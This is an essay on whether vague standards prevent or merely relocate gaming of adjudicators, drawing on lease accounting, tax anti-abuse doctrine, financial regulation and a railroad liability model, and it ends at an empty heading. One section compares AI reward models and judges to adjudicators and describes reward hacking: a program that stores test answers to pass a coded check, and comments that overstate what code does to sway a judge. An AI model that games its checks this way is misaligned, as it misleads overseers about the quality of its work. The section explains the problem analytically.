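# Vague standards and the gaming of adjudicators, from law and accounting to AI judges

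## Rules, standards and the people who apply them

A legal command can be a rule or a standard. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before anyone acts, while an adjudicator settles the content of a standard by judgment, case by case and usually after the act. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) illustrates the difference with speed limits. Under a limit of 65 mph, a driver doing 66 has broken the law and a driver doing 65 has not, regardless of the circumstances. Under a law to drive "no faster than is reasonable", the adjudicator has to consider the weather, the traffic and the road before deciding. The adjudicator is a judge or jury in court, an auditor in accounting, and a human rater or another AI model in the training of AI systems.

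People who know exactly what a rule forbids can comply with it and still defeat its purpose. The usual remedy is to replace the rule with a vaguer standard and trust an adjudicator to recognise the evasion. Sceptics reply that strategic behaviour then takes other forms: parties argue more, look for friendlier adjudicators, exploit uncertainty, try to influence whoever decides, or become too cautious. The dispute began in law and accounting, and it now applies to AI because developers train models against trained AI judges that score the quality of an answer instead of checking it against a fixed test.

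Rules and standards differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Before lawmakers can write a speed limit, they have to consider wet and dry roads, day and night. If they write "reasonable speed", they can leave all of that to the courts. Korobkin therefore describes the public costs of rules as front-loaded and those of standards as back-loaded, and Louis Kaplow's economic analysis of the two rests on the same difference in timing. A driver can look up a rule, but under a standard he has to predict what someone will decide.

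### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means raising one's chance of a favourable ruling without better serving the purpose of the command. Computer scientists who study how people respond to automated decisions make much the same distinction in causal terms. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) treats a person's response as an intervention on her features, X, which can affect both the prediction Ŷ, used to make the decision, and the target Y, which Ŷ is meant to predict. The response is improvement if it causes a positive change in Y, and gaming if it changes Ŷ but not Y.

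A lender's scoring formula might count both unpaid debts and the number of credit cards an applicant holds. An applicant who pays off her debts becomes more likely to repay the next loan. One who cancels two unused cards because she has heard that the formula counts them improves her score without changing her likelihood of repaying. To tell these cases apart, the lender needs to know how the same person's repayment would have differed if she had changed those features, a counterfactual that its records don't contain.

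Real applicants often combine genuine improvement with gaming. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) models agents whose true qualification depends on the combination of the two, while the classifier observes only the values they report. Auditors and judges face a milder version of this problem, since most of their information comes from parties with a stake in the answer.

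Under the definition, a party can game a command while telling only the truth, and its motive can be fear as well as greed.

A party can try to win a ruling by changing its conduct, its account of that conduct, or the adjudicator, either by getting a different one or by influencing how that person sees the case. A speeding driver can brake for the fifty metres in front of the camera, tell the officer about a sick passenger, or contest the ticket in whichever court has the more lenient magistrate. None of these is always gaming. If the passenger really is sick, the driver's account helps the court reach the right result, and Korobkin's example of a justified exception is a driver taking a sick friend to hospital.

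### A lease at 89.9%

A US accounting rule on leases gives a numerical example of all three. A firm that borrows money to buy a machine must show the debt on its balance sheet. A firm that leases the machine for most of its life takes on a very similar obligation, so accountants need a way to tell a disguised purchase from a plain rental. In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting principles, set several tests for this. (Accountants call all such pronouncements "standards", whether or not they are standards in the legal sense.) The best known was the 90% test, as Weil explained in *How Leases Play A Shadowy Role In Accounting* (2004), an article for the *Wall Street Journal*. If the present value of the minimum lease payments was at least 90% of the property's value, the firm had to treat the lease much like debt. Below 90%, and subject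 to some other tests, the firm reported the commitment in the footnotes instead.

Suppose a firm wants a $1,000,000 machine that will last fifteen years. It signs a ten-year lease, which stays below another of the thresholds, 75% of useful life. With a discount rate of 6% and a payment of A at the end of each year, the present value of the lease is A × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁰) / 0.06, or about 7.36 × A. If the annual payments are $122,281, the present value is $900,000, and the firm has to report a liability of that amount on its balance sheet. Lowering the payments by $136 a year, to $122,145, reduces the present value to $899,000 and lets the firm disclose the lease only in a footnote.

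Firms did this in practice. Weil reports that the railroad operator Union Pacific, when it built a $260 million headquarters in Omaha, guaranteed 89.9% of the construction costs under its first lease and 85% of the building's costs under the next. Neither lease appeared on its balance sheet. Staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2005), found that lease terms clustered close to the bright lines without crossing them. By the newspaper's count, companies in the S&P 500 had $482 billion of lease commitments off their balance sheets, equal to about 8% of the debt they did report. Not all of that was gaming. The drugstore chain CVS told Weil that it leased to avoid exposure to volatile property markets, and its rival Walgreen denied that it structured leases with the accounting in mind. The total is therefore weak evidence of how much gaming there was. The clustering just under the line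 is much better evidence, because a firm with ordinary commercial motives has no reason to choose 89.9%.

A standard can express the purpose of a numerical threshold without setting one. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 17 Leases*, an international pronouncement since replaced, required a firm to record an asset and a liability if the lease transferred "substantially all the risks and rewards" of ownership. Under that test, the figure of $899,000 does not settle how to record the lease. The auditor has to work out who loses if the machine becomes obsolete, who gains if it holds its value, and who pays when it breaks.

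The firm might respond by cutting the lease to five years at the same annual payment. This lowers the present value to about $515,000 and leaves the owner to find another user for the remaining ten years. Real risk has passed back to the owner, so reporting the lease in a footnote is now honest. The standard has produced an improvement, as its supporters hope. The firm might instead shift risk only on paper, by adding a clause that makes the owner bear losses in an event neither side expects.

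The firm can also leave the lease unchanged and commission a twelve-page memo from an accounting adviser on why the owner retains significant risks. If the memo points out a repair obligation that the auditor had missed, it makes the ruling more accurate. But if the adviser started from the wanted conclusion and left out the clauses that count against it, the memo improves the firm's chances with the auditor without making the balance sheet more accurate.

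The firm can also sound out several auditors and hire the one with the most accommodating view of "substantially all", without changing the machine, the contract or the description of the contract.

The remaining response is caution, and it comes from a different sort of firm. A company might plan an ordinary seven-year rental that no careful accountant would call a purchase. Its managers cannot be sure that the auditor will agree, or that a regulator will agree with the auditor three years later, so they drop the plan or take out a loan and buy instead. They have given up a legitimate transaction to avoid an adverse ruling, and investors are no better informed. This behavior fits the definition of gaming, even though the managers are only being timid.

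Accounting researchers have run experiments with lease cases that partly answer how often firms choose each of these.

### How the two forms mix

In 2016 the FASB finally replaced the US percentages with a new pronouncement that uses the phrases "the major part" of an asset's life and "substantially all" of its value. Deloitte's *Retail & Distribution Spotlight* (2017) noted that the change could leave firms less room to structure leases around the line, but that practice might not change much because the FASB's implementation guidance let firms keep using thresholds similar to the old ones. The larger reform was to put almost every lease on the balance sheet, whichever class it falls into, which removes most of the reason to care about the classification. There is an exception for leases of twelve months or less, which is again a bright-line rule.

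So people could keep applying the old 90% line out of habit, even under a standard. Korobkin describes the same process in courts. Suppose a law obliges landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a judge finds that an apartment without heating fails the test. If later judges each reach the same result by their own reasoning, the law remains a standard that courts happen to apply consistently. Once they cite the first decision as settling the matter, an unheated apartment is uninhabitable by rule. A rule can become a standard just as easily. If judges frequently waive a 65 mph limit for good reasons, it comes to work like a duty to drive reasonably. Korobkin therefore places commands on a spectrum from rules to standards. One of his examples near the middle is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, in which a court refused to enforce certain liability waivers that offend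 public policy and listed six factors relevant to the decision. People could learn from the list which facts would matter, but not how much weight each would carry.

Even the 90% test required some judgment, because a discount rate is an estimate. The lease that sat exactly on the line falls to 89.6% if the rate is 6.1% instead of 6%. The 1976 pronouncement also stated the broad principle about benefits and risks alongside its numbers, though critics told Weil that only the numbers counted in practice. Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the British government, found that regulators rarely use either form alone. They attach guidelines and safe harbours to broad goals and qualify detailed rules with exceptions.

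### Coded rewards, reward models and AI judges

AI developers make a similar choice of form when they train a model by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an output, and some procedure gives the output a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Over many rounds, the policy shifts towards whatever scores highly.

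A developer who wants programs that sort lists can score them with ordinary code that runs each program on twenty lists and awards a point if it returns all twenty in order. This coded reward resembles a rule and has the same weakness, because a program that stores the twenty correct answers and cannot sort any other list also earns the point.

Nobody knows how to write such a check for a clear explanation or a tactful letter, so developers use a learned judge. One kind is a reward model, which is trained on human judgments, such as which of two answers a person preferred, to predict how good people would find a new answer. Another is an AI judge, a language model that receives an output with instructions or criteria and returns a score. Either one resembles an adjudicator applying a standard when its task is to decide whether an output is good. A capable judge that reads the sorting program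 would probably notice the stored answers, but it would also read the comments in the code, including any that overstate what the program does. A policy normally can't choose its judge, but it writes most of the text on which the judge bases its decision.

A reward model resembles a human adjudicator only imperfectly. Once trained, it has fixed parameters and gives the same output the same score each time, so what it rewards is in one sense settled before the policy writes anything. It is something like a rule that nobody can read, whose boundaries the policy finds by trial and error over far more attempts than any litigant could make. The policy also needs no motive, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely whether or not anything in it amounts to wanting a good score. The definition of gaming still applies because it refers only to effects. AI researchers call it reward hacking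 when the score rises without a matching rise in the quality it stands for.

AI developers also mix rules and standards. They may combine coded tests with a judge's score, or give the judge a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. A rubric is a little closer to a rule than the *Tunkl* factors were, since it fixes both the criteria and their weights.

### The relocation claim

The relocation claim is that replacing a rule with a standard moves gaming from the text to the adjudicator rather than removing it. In the lease example, it predicts that once the firm stops setting its payments at $899,000, it will put its effort into memos and choosing an auditor. The claim would be false if total gaming fell after the switch, meaning that fewer firms hid their debts and there was no matching growth in slanted memos, auditor shopping, pressure on regulators or abandoned rentals.

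Results in between are likely. Suppose a hundred firms disguise purchases as rentals under the 90% line, and forty still manage it under the standard, using good arguments and pliable auditors. Gaming has relocated, but sixty disguised purchases have gone, so the claim as stated is wrong. If fifty other firms gave up genuine rentals out of fear in the same period, the tally changes again, and there is no obvious way to weigh a hidden debt against a lost rental. The claim therefore cannot be established by examples of clever memos or refuted by the disappearance of leases at 89.9%.

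Gaming a number is also easier to see than gaming an auditor's judgment. The SEC's staff could see leases bunched under the threshold, but when a firm persuades its auditor, the resulting opinion looks the same as one the auditor reached unaided. A simple before-and-after comparison will therefore tend to make standards look better than they are. Decker's review, which reflects research up to 2015, found little systematic empirical work on the choice between rules and standards. Its case studies linked detailed rules in accounting to creative compliance, and broad goals in some other fields to over- and under-compliance by smaller firms, often alongside a new trade of compliance consultants. This pattern roughly fits the relocation claim, but the cases come from different industries and nobody measured the total amount of gaming in any of them.

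## The case that standards defeat gaming and the case that they move it

Nobody has measured the total amount of gaming under rules or standards, so lawyers and economists have argued mostly from theory and single cases. The case for standards begins with the three costs that Louis Kaplow distinguished in his 1992 article *Rules versus Standards*. Lawmakers bear the cost of writing a command, the people subject to it bear the cost of learning what it requires, and courts bear most of the cost of applying it. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to learn and apply because each person who takes legal advice and each judge who hears a case has to repeat some of the study that lawmakers put into a rule.

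Whether a rule or a standard costs less depends on how often the same situation comes up. Suppose a rule on chemical waste costs $900,000 more to research and draft than a duty to dispose of waste "reasonably", but makes each later dispute $3,000 cheaper to decide. The rule pays for itself after 300 disputes. If there are only forty, the standard is cheaper. Korobkin makes a similar point about change over time. As a safety device gets cheaper, leaving it out may be sensible for a manufacturer one year and negligent the next. A rule permitting the omission would need amending, while a duty to install "cost-justified" precautions leads to the right result in both years.

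A standard can be easier to learn than a rule. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to put a by-product in a landfill near some houses. If the law requires him only to do what other firms in the trade do, he probably knows what that is already, and a complicated rule would take him longer to learn. If the law instead permits "reasonable" disposal, he has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives before he can guess what a court would decide.

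None of this yet shows that standards are harder to game, and Kaplow removed one popular reason for thinking so. He pointed out that lawmakers can make a rule as detailed as they like (a speed limit could vary with the rain and the hour), and that a judge can apply a standard crudely. Critics who say that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct tend to compare a simple rule with a standard whose judge considers everything relevant, so they are comparing a simple command with a complex one. By Kaplow's reasoning, the 90% lease test may have failed because it was simple. A longer rule that also tested who bears the loss on an obsolete machine might have caught more of the disguised purchases.

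### A standard behind the rules

David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, explained why adding detail might not be enough. His 1999 article *Formalism in the Tax Law* starts from the fact that taxpayers choose their transactions with the tax rules in mind. Lawmakers write a simple rule that works for the common case but gives the wrong answer in a rare one. That error would do little harm in most fields, but a tax adviser who notices it can sell a hundred clients a transaction that exploits it, and the rare case becomes common. Lawmakers then have to add a provision to close the gap, and the new provision has odd cases of its own. The waste example assumed that the number of disputes didn't depend on how lawmakers wrote the command, but in tax it depends on the mistakes in the rule.

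Weisbach's remedy is an anti-abuse standard, a general power to disregard transactions that fit the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose. Lawmakers can then write short rules for ordinary transactions without having to foresee every trick, because the standard covers the strange ones. In 1994 the US Treasury issued a regulation of this kind, which lets the tax commissioner recast any partnership transaction that is inconsistent with the intent of the partnership tax rules. In 2010 Congress added to the tax code the judge-made "economic substance" doctrine, which denies tax benefits to transactions that change little apart from the taxes owed.

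For the most part, only the government can use such a power. It may argue that a company's purchase of its own shares was "really" a dividend, but a company that has paid a dividend normally can't claim that it was "really" a share purchase. Taxpayers are bound by the form they chose, so they can't easily exploit the vagueness.

Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, wants Congress to adopt a general anti-abuse rule for the whole tax code. He counts more than a million words in the code and over four million more in the regulations. Those totals only weakly support Weisbach's account of how the law grows, because Avi-Yonah reports another common explanation, that Congress has filled the code with provisions meant to steer behaviour rather than raise revenue. An anti-abuse standard is also not the only possible remedy. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) allows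 that complexity can sometimes be worthwhile, because if a more complicated regime discourages manipulation, people may spend less on learning the law and building convoluted arrangements than they would under a simple one.

In an invented example, a tax shelter costs $1 million to design and saves the client $20 million. Under clear rules with a gap in them, the client gains $19 million for certain. An anti-abuse standard is then added, with a $4 million penalty if the client loses. If the chance of losing is 80%, the expected gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 4 − 1, or −$0.2 million, and the client drops the plan. The standard deters the shelter even though nobody at the tax authority anticipated it.

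But the client can spend $1.5 million on a legal opinion and an economist's report that make the shelter look like ordinary business. If these lower the chance of losing to 60%, the expected gain is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 4 − 1 − 1.5, or $3.1 million, so the client goes ahead with the shelter. Under the old rules the two documents would have been worth nothing, because the wording already settled the matter in the client's favour. Under the standard they turn a small expected loss into a profit. The reform has therefore cut the return on the shelter from $19 million to $3.1 million, but it has also made advocacy profitable.

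The example supports only part of the claim that standards relocate gaming. Gaming has moved, since the client now spends more on persuasion than on design, but the treasury's expected tax loss has also fallen from $20 million to $8 million. Whether total gaming falls across the economy depends on how many clients fit the first calculation and how many can pay to move into the second. The standard would achieve nothing only if very good arguments for bad shelters were cheap and widely available.

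### Whether vague law can be certain law

A familiar objection to anti-abuse standards is that they leave honest taxpayers unsure what they owe. This assumes that rules are more certain than standards, which John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, disputed in *Rules and Principles: A Theory of Legal Certainty* (2002). He accepted that rules are more certain for simple, stable conduct that doesn't involve large sums, but argued that principles, as writers on regulation usually call broad standards, are more certain in complex, changing fields where large sums are at stake.

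Braithwaite reasons that every precise rule in such a field shows well-advised people exactly how far they can go. Lawmakers respond with an exception, advisers find a way round it, and after some decades there are thousands of overlapping provisions that advisers can set against one another. A reader may understand each provision and still be unable to predict how they apply together to a new financial product. Braithwaite blames this uncertainty on the precision of the rules combined with the money available for exploiting it.

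He had seen something similar when he and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States. Australian inspectors judged each home against 31 broad standards, such as whether residents had privacy and dignity, while American inspectors had several hundred detailed requirements. The Australian ratings were more consistent. An inspector can't check hundreds of items in a few days, so different inspectors pay attention to different ones. This is good evidence that precise requirements don't always produce predictable verdicts, but it is weaker evidence about tax, because nursing homes don't usually employ specialists to redesign their affairs around the inspector's list.

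Braithwaite (2003), in *Making tax law more certain*, set out how a legislature could apply the theory. It would first enact overarching principles that bind taxpayers, including a general principle against avoidance, and then a set of rules for the complex area. Under the statute, the principles would override the rules in any conflict. For the most common transactions, perhaps a dozen kinds, the legislature would add more specific rules that serve only as worked examples, each followed by an explanation of how it follows the principles. A lease test drafted this way could keep the 90% figure as an illustration. If a firm's lease came to 89.9% but the firm kept every real risk of ownership, it would still have to report the debt.

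The Australian government began to draft some tax law on similar lines. In *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* (2005), Greg Pinder described how the Treasury was phasing in the method for new measures and for amendments that did not need extensive rewriting. He argued that the resulting law could be more certain, less complex and more flexible than the detailed drafting it replaced. Pinder worked in the Treasury's tax design division, so his paper is best read as a statement of the drafters' hopes.

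Braithwaite's theory needs judges, officials and advisers to understand the principles in roughly the same way. Cristie Ford agrees in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010). She concedes that rules are more certain than principles in the abstract, but argues that in practice predictability comes from a shared understanding between regulators and the firms they regulate. She calls the people who develop this understanding together an "interpretive community". Without one, the text of a standard may provide very little certainty. For several years Montana, for example, had no numerical speed limit, only a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. It repealed the provision in 1999 after the state's supreme court held it too vague to satisfy constitutional due process. Ford mentions the case but cautions that traffic law and securities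 law are not really analogous, because conduct in finance is much more complex and the officials are much more expert.

American tax law shows that even judges do not always share an understanding. Under the traditional anti-abuse doctrines, Choi writes in *The substantive canons of tax law*, judges are supposed to weigh several facts about the taxpayer's case and ignore the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which creates inconsistency. Choi proposes that courts treat the doctrines as presumptions that a statute's text or purpose can rebut. Braithwaite's paper addresses a related difficulty, what to do when judges revert to their old habit of putting the rules first. His claim about certainty therefore depends on adjudicators sharing an understanding, which a legislature cannot bring about just by passing a statute.

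### How broad standards narrow again

In 1991 the socio-legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan made the opposing case in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, which examined British attempts to stop companies from keeping debts off their balance sheets. Companies had practised what the two called creative compliance, satisfying the wording of the law while defeating its purpose. Reformers responded with broad tests of economic substance. McBarnet and Whelan doubted that the tests would stay broad, because everyone who had to work with them had reasons to want narrower ones.

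Managers complain, with some justification, that they can't plan around a test when they learn the result only afterwards, so they ask for guidance. If the regulator replies that a lease of under ten years will normally be acceptable, it has set a threshold, and firms can write leases of nine years and eleven months. A large company may also negotiate a doubtful accounting treatment with its auditor, and perhaps with the regulator's staff, until they all agree on how the standard applies. Its advisers then describe the result to their other clients as accepted practice.

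The company can also buy an opinion from a leading barrister that the treatment is defensible. An auditor who wants to reject the treatment then has to contradict a named authority and may lose the client as well. This pressure can help the company even if the opinion is wrong.

The FASB's later guidance on leases fits this account rather well, because it let firms keep using thresholds close to the old percentages. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, also describes strong pressures in American business law to demand and produce rule-like provisions. Directors' duties of loyalty and care are about as broad as legal duties can be, yet courts have applied them repeatedly and given them a structure with many of the features of rules.

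The directors' duty also shows that narrowing need not be gaming. Korobkin's rule about unheated apartments, for instance, protects tenants. McBarnet and Whelan's mechanism is gaming only when the people who ask for a clearer line get one that lets them defeat the standard's purpose. Braithwaite's scheme partly answers this problem, because its guidance never binds and firms that cling to the wording can still be punished. But in practice it is hard to punish someone for doing what official guidance permitted. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, noted early signs that the tribunal hearing appeals from Britain's financial regulator might demand considerable precision about what conduct the regulator had wanted, even where no detailed provision applied.

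A regulator could refuse to give guidance, and Muchmore's *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* (2016) offers some support for doing so. He argues that a steady, moderate level of legal uncertainty is likely to do less harm than large swings between certainty and uncertainty. He adds that arguments for certainty are often disguised arguments about who should gain and who should lose. If he is right, a regulator should consider who is asking for a safe harbour before it publishes another one. But refusing all guidance would also hurt a company that wants to rent a machine for seven years and has no scheme in mind, and such a company is less able to pay for a private opinion.

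### Black's paradoxes

Black studied the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks and insurers and had announced a "more principles-based" approach in 2007. She identified seven paradoxes. In each, the feature that makes principles attractive can also produce the opposite of what the regulator wants. In the paradox of interpretation, a broad principle may make a firm's responsibilities clearer to some readers but harder for others, particularly lawyers, to interpret. In the closely related paradox of communication, stating the purpose of a requirement can help a regulator explain itself but can also hinder communication.

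The paradox of compliance bears more directly on gaming. Principles let firms choose how to meet a goal, and supporters expect firms to use that freedom to innovate. But a firm that doesn't know what enforcers will accept may stick to the most conservative method available. A bank required to treat its customers fairly could explain a mortgage in two clear pages, but its compliance department may prefer to send the forty pages that other banks send. The bank feels safer even though the customer understands less, so this is overcompliance in the sense of taking more care than the purpose requires.

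Enforcement produces a similar result on the regulator's side. Broad principles, unlike detailed rules, allow officials to act against conduct that nobody foresaw. But Black argues that in practice officials can become reluctant to find a breach, particularly when there is little political support for being tough. The power Weisbach relies on then exists in law but is seldom used. In the tax example, the client's chance of losing falls from 80% to perhaps 20%, even though it has bought no expert reports.

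Black's remaining paradoxes concern how firms work internally and how they relate to the regulator. Principles give compliance departments a larger role and can overload them. She cites research suggesting that these departments were among the least developed parts of financial institutions. Principles can encourage an ethical culture, but they also require firms to treat compliance as a risk calculation, which can hinder that culture. They can also help build trust between firms and regulators, but they work only where much of that trust already exists.

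These paradoxes do not amount to the claim that standards move gaming elsewhere. Excessive caution by a bank and excessive caution by its regulator are opposite errors, and Black thinks supporters' hopes and critics' fears can come true at once in different parts of the same regime. She also writes that detailed rules would not necessarily avoid many of the paradoxes. A compliance officer facing several thousand pages of rules has plenty of reasons to copy other banks. Her account does establish that one can't judge a standard by its text. A firm's response depends on what it expects officials to do, and economic models of legal uncertainty can yield extra caution or extra risk-taking depending on the spread of those expectations.

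### Who can afford to argue

If advocacy matters more under standards, so does the ability to pay for it. Marc Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* explains why money is only part of the advantage. It distinguishes "one-shotters", who go to court rarely, from "repeat players", such as insurers and government agencies, which handle many similar cases. A repeat player gains expertise, spreads the cost of preparing an argument over many disputes and gets to know the officials. Because it can tolerate losing a particular case, it can also plan for the precedents it wants.

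An insurer with a duty to treat customers "fairly" might have 200 disputes and have behaved badly in 50 of them. It could settle those 50, paying the customers well and asking for confidentiality, and go to trial in a few cases where the customer was plainly unreasonable. Every resulting judgment may be correct on its facts, but a later judge who reads the judgments will get a distorted idea of what "fairly" requires, because the bad cases never reached a court. The 50 customers have no reason to object, since each has one claim and would rather have the money than a precedent.

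Standards give the insurer more chances to do this because more disputes reach trial under them. In the economic model of litigation that Korobkin describes, parties go to trial only when the claimant rates her chances higher than the defendant does. Take a claim for $1 million that would cost each party $100,000 to litigate. If the claimant puts her chances at 70%, she expects $600,000 after costs and won't settle for less. If the insurer puts her chances at 40%, it expects to lose $500,000 including its own costs and won't pay more, so they can't settle. If a clear rule led both to estimate 55%, the claimant would accept anything above $450,000 and the insurer would pay up to $650,000, so they would settle.

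Using Galanter against standards presents two difficulties. First, repeat players are not always the gamers. A tax authority handles more tax cases than any taxpayer, and it can start with the most outrageous shelter it has found and use that case to build an anti-abuse precedent. Second, Galanter observed that repeat players also lobby for favourable rules, and one-shotters are no better at lobbying than at litigation. His essay therefore shows that experienced parties do well under law of any form. Supporting the relocation claim would require evidence that their advantage is larger when the law's content comes from cases than when it comes from a drafting committee.

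### Gaming the drafters

A fair comparison of rules and standards has to include both the planner who exploits a gap in a rule after enactment and the lobbyist who may have put it there. Tax rulemaking is an obvious place to look for such lobbying, because companies that would pay more under a stricter rule have a strong incentive to comment on the draft and hire lawyers to challenge it, while the gain is spread thinly over millions of people who are unlikely to have heard of it. Galle and Shay (2023) argue that the procedures of American administrative law, including court challenges to regulations the tax authority has not yet enforced, bias tax rulemaking against raising revenue. One of their examples is a regulation that lets multinational companies opt out of part of a tax on foreign profits that Congress enacted in 2017.

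Kaplow's point about timing also implies that people have reason to influence whoever gives a law its content, whether that happens before people act or afterwards. If moving from rules to standards shifts gaming towards adjudicators, moving back would shift some of it towards drafters. A favour from a drafter is worth more than one from an adjudicator, because it applies to everyone in the same position and lasts until somebody repeals it. An auditor's leniency, for example, covers one set of accounts, at least until other firms learn of it. On the other hand, agencies usually publish draft rules and the comments on them, while finance directors argue with their auditors in private.

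Cunningham objects to comparing rules with standards. He argues that whole systems of corporate, securities or accounting law always contain both, and that the provisions change one another's effect. US securities law, for example, has many specific disclosure requirements, but a company can meet all of them in a document that still violates the law's broad prohibitions on fraud. Counting the provisions of each kind would not show this. Black makes a related distinction between principles in the rulebook and principles in the regulator's practice, either of which can exist without the other. British Columbia's legislature passed a principles-based securities act in 2004 that never came into force, but the province's securities commission began to administer the old law in the spirit of the new one.

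Cunningham also asks why so many officials praise "principles-based" systems if none exists. They may want to make firms more cautious by leaving enforcers discretion, or to revive professional ethics after the fraud at the energy company Enron. He finds both explanations credible, but thinks competition between jurisdictions explains the facts best. Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, describe their law as principles-based to discourage federal intervention, and the promoters of international accounting pronouncements use the same label against their American rival. A researcher who compares a "principles-based" country with a "rules-based" one may therefore be comparing promotional labels.

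His objection does not answer the strongest arguments for standards, because hardly anyone in this debate proposes to abolish rules. Weisbach wants simple rules backed by an anti-abuse standard, and Braithwaite wants binding principles with rules as examples. Ford suggests that some requirements, such as the capital a bank must hold, may work best as bright lines. Black noted that after the FSA turned to principles, its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. The practical question is whether adjudicators should have the power to look past the rules to their purpose. Applied to that question, the relocation claim is that when a legislature adds such a power, the resulting advocacy, auditor shopping, influence and needless caution will be at least as large as the loophole-hunting that stops.

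### What the two sides disagree about

Put this way, much of the dispute is factual, including whether aggressive conduct falls when an adjudicator can consider purpose. Weisbach's argument depends on a substantial number of planners giving up, as the client did in the first calculation. If they do, the argument could hold even if spending on lawyers rises considerably. Any assessment must also count the legitimate transactions that people abandon out of fear. Ideally, the evidence would come from the same or similar people under both a rule and a standard, because countries and industries differ in too many other ways.

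Whether a vague standard defeats gaming or moves it also depends on how much adjudicators differ when they see the same facts. If any two auditors would reach the same view of a lease, a firm gains nothing by interviewing five of them, and Braithwaite is right that a broad principle can be predictable. But if one in five would approve almost anything, the firm only needs to find that one. Choi's observation that judges handle anti-abuse doctrines inconsistently shows some variation in American tax cases, but it doesn't establish how often a different judge would have changed the tax bill.

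The sides also disagree about whether parties can sway an adjudicator in ways unrelated to the merits. McBarnet and Whelan worry about influence that lasts beyond the case, through guidance and accepted practice. The sociologist Lauren Edelman has argued that American courts came to defer to companies' own compliance procedures as evidence of compliance. Showing that well-funded parties win more often would not settle the question, because they may also choose better cases or behave better. To test it, researchers would need to hold the conduct fixed and vary the argument.

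Ford thinks institutions can make adjudicators good enough at a bearable cost. She reads the 2008 financial crisis as a failure of supervision rather than of principles-based regulation, and says regulators need enough staff, reliable information about the industry, the capacity to scrutinise that information independently, and a healthy scepticism. Without these, she writes, a system in which firms and regulators develop the content of principles together can become self-regulation. Her conditions are sensible, but they make the defence of standards hard to refute, because after any failure a supporter can say that the regulators were too few or too trusting. To test the defence, someone would have to specify the necessary staff, information and independence in advance, then see whether gaming falls where regulators have them.

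## How uncertainty produces both overcompliance and risk-taking

Supporters and critics of standards argue mostly about adjudicators. Many economists who study law think instead that the uncertainty a vague standard creates matters most. A party has to act before it knows what the adjudicator will require. Its best response may be to take too much care or too little, even if it hires no advisers and the adjudicator is right on average.

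### A railroad and its sparks

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed how the same calculation can produce both overcompliance and risk-taking. One of their examples is a railroad whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. Calfee and Craswell measure the railroad's harmful activity, but the argument also works if one measures its care.

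Let x be the amount the railroad spends on preventing fires, in thousands of dollars a year, and let H(x) be the fire damage it can expect to cause at that level of spending. The law requires "reasonable precautions", and after a fire a court decides how much spending would have been reasonable. If the railroad spent less than this threshold, it pays for all the damage. If it spent at least as much, it pays nothing. P(x) is the chance that the threshold turns out to be higher than x, which would make the railroad liable. The railroad therefore chooses x to minimise

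x + P(x)·H(x).

Society as a whole wants to minimise x + H(x), because somebody bears the fire damage whether or not the railroad pays for it. The best level of care, x*, is the point at which one more dollar of prevention saves exactly one dollar of damage, so that H′(x*) = −1. A railroad that knew the threshold to be x* would spend exactly that. If it is uncertain, its costs at x* change with each extra dollar of care at the rate

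[1 − P(x*)] + P′(x*)·H(x*).

The first term is positive and pushes care down. It reflects the chance that the railroad will escape liability, in which case the extra prevention benefits only the farmers. The second term is negative, since more care lowers the chance of liability, and it pushes care up. An extra dollar spent on care may move the railroad just above the threshold and spare it from paying any damages. The railroad takes too much care if the second term is larger in magnitude and too little if the first is.

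Suppose H(x) = 100/x. Spending 5 leaves expected damage of 20, and spending 10 leaves 10. The best level of care is 10, where prevention and damage add up to 20. Suppose also that the threshold is normally distributed around 10, so that the court is right on average. Call the standard deviation the spread.

| Spread of the threshold | Care the railroad chooses | Chance that the court accepts it | Railroad's expected cost |
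|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known threshold) | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 95% | 12.1 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 60% | 14.8 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 47% | 14.7 |

With a spread of 1, raising care from 10 to 11 cuts the chance of liability from 50% to 16%. The railroad's expected payment falls from 5 to about 1.4, a saving of about 3.6 for a cost of 1. With a spread of 20, the same step cuts the chance of liability only from 50% to 48% and saves about 0.6, so the railroad does better to spend less. The incentives to spend more and to spend less cancel at a spread of about 8.

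The example simplifies by assuming that the railroad cares only about its average cost and knows exactly how likely each threshold is, that every fire reaches court, and that the farmers can do nothing to protect their fields. Calfee and Craswell show that a party that dislikes risk has a stronger incentive to overcomply than the railroad does, because it will pay extra to avoid the chance of a large bill.

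Advocacy is the most important omission for the relocation claim, because the example lets the railroad improve its chances only by preventing fires. Suppose the railroad can also pay 1 for an engineer's report that persuades courts to set the threshold 2 lower, around 8, with the same spread of 1. It then buys the report and spends about 9.7 on care, which is slightly too little, whereas before it spent too much. Its expected cost, including the report, falls from 12.1 to 11.2. Advocacy is therefore a partial substitute for overcompliance.

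### What the penalty does

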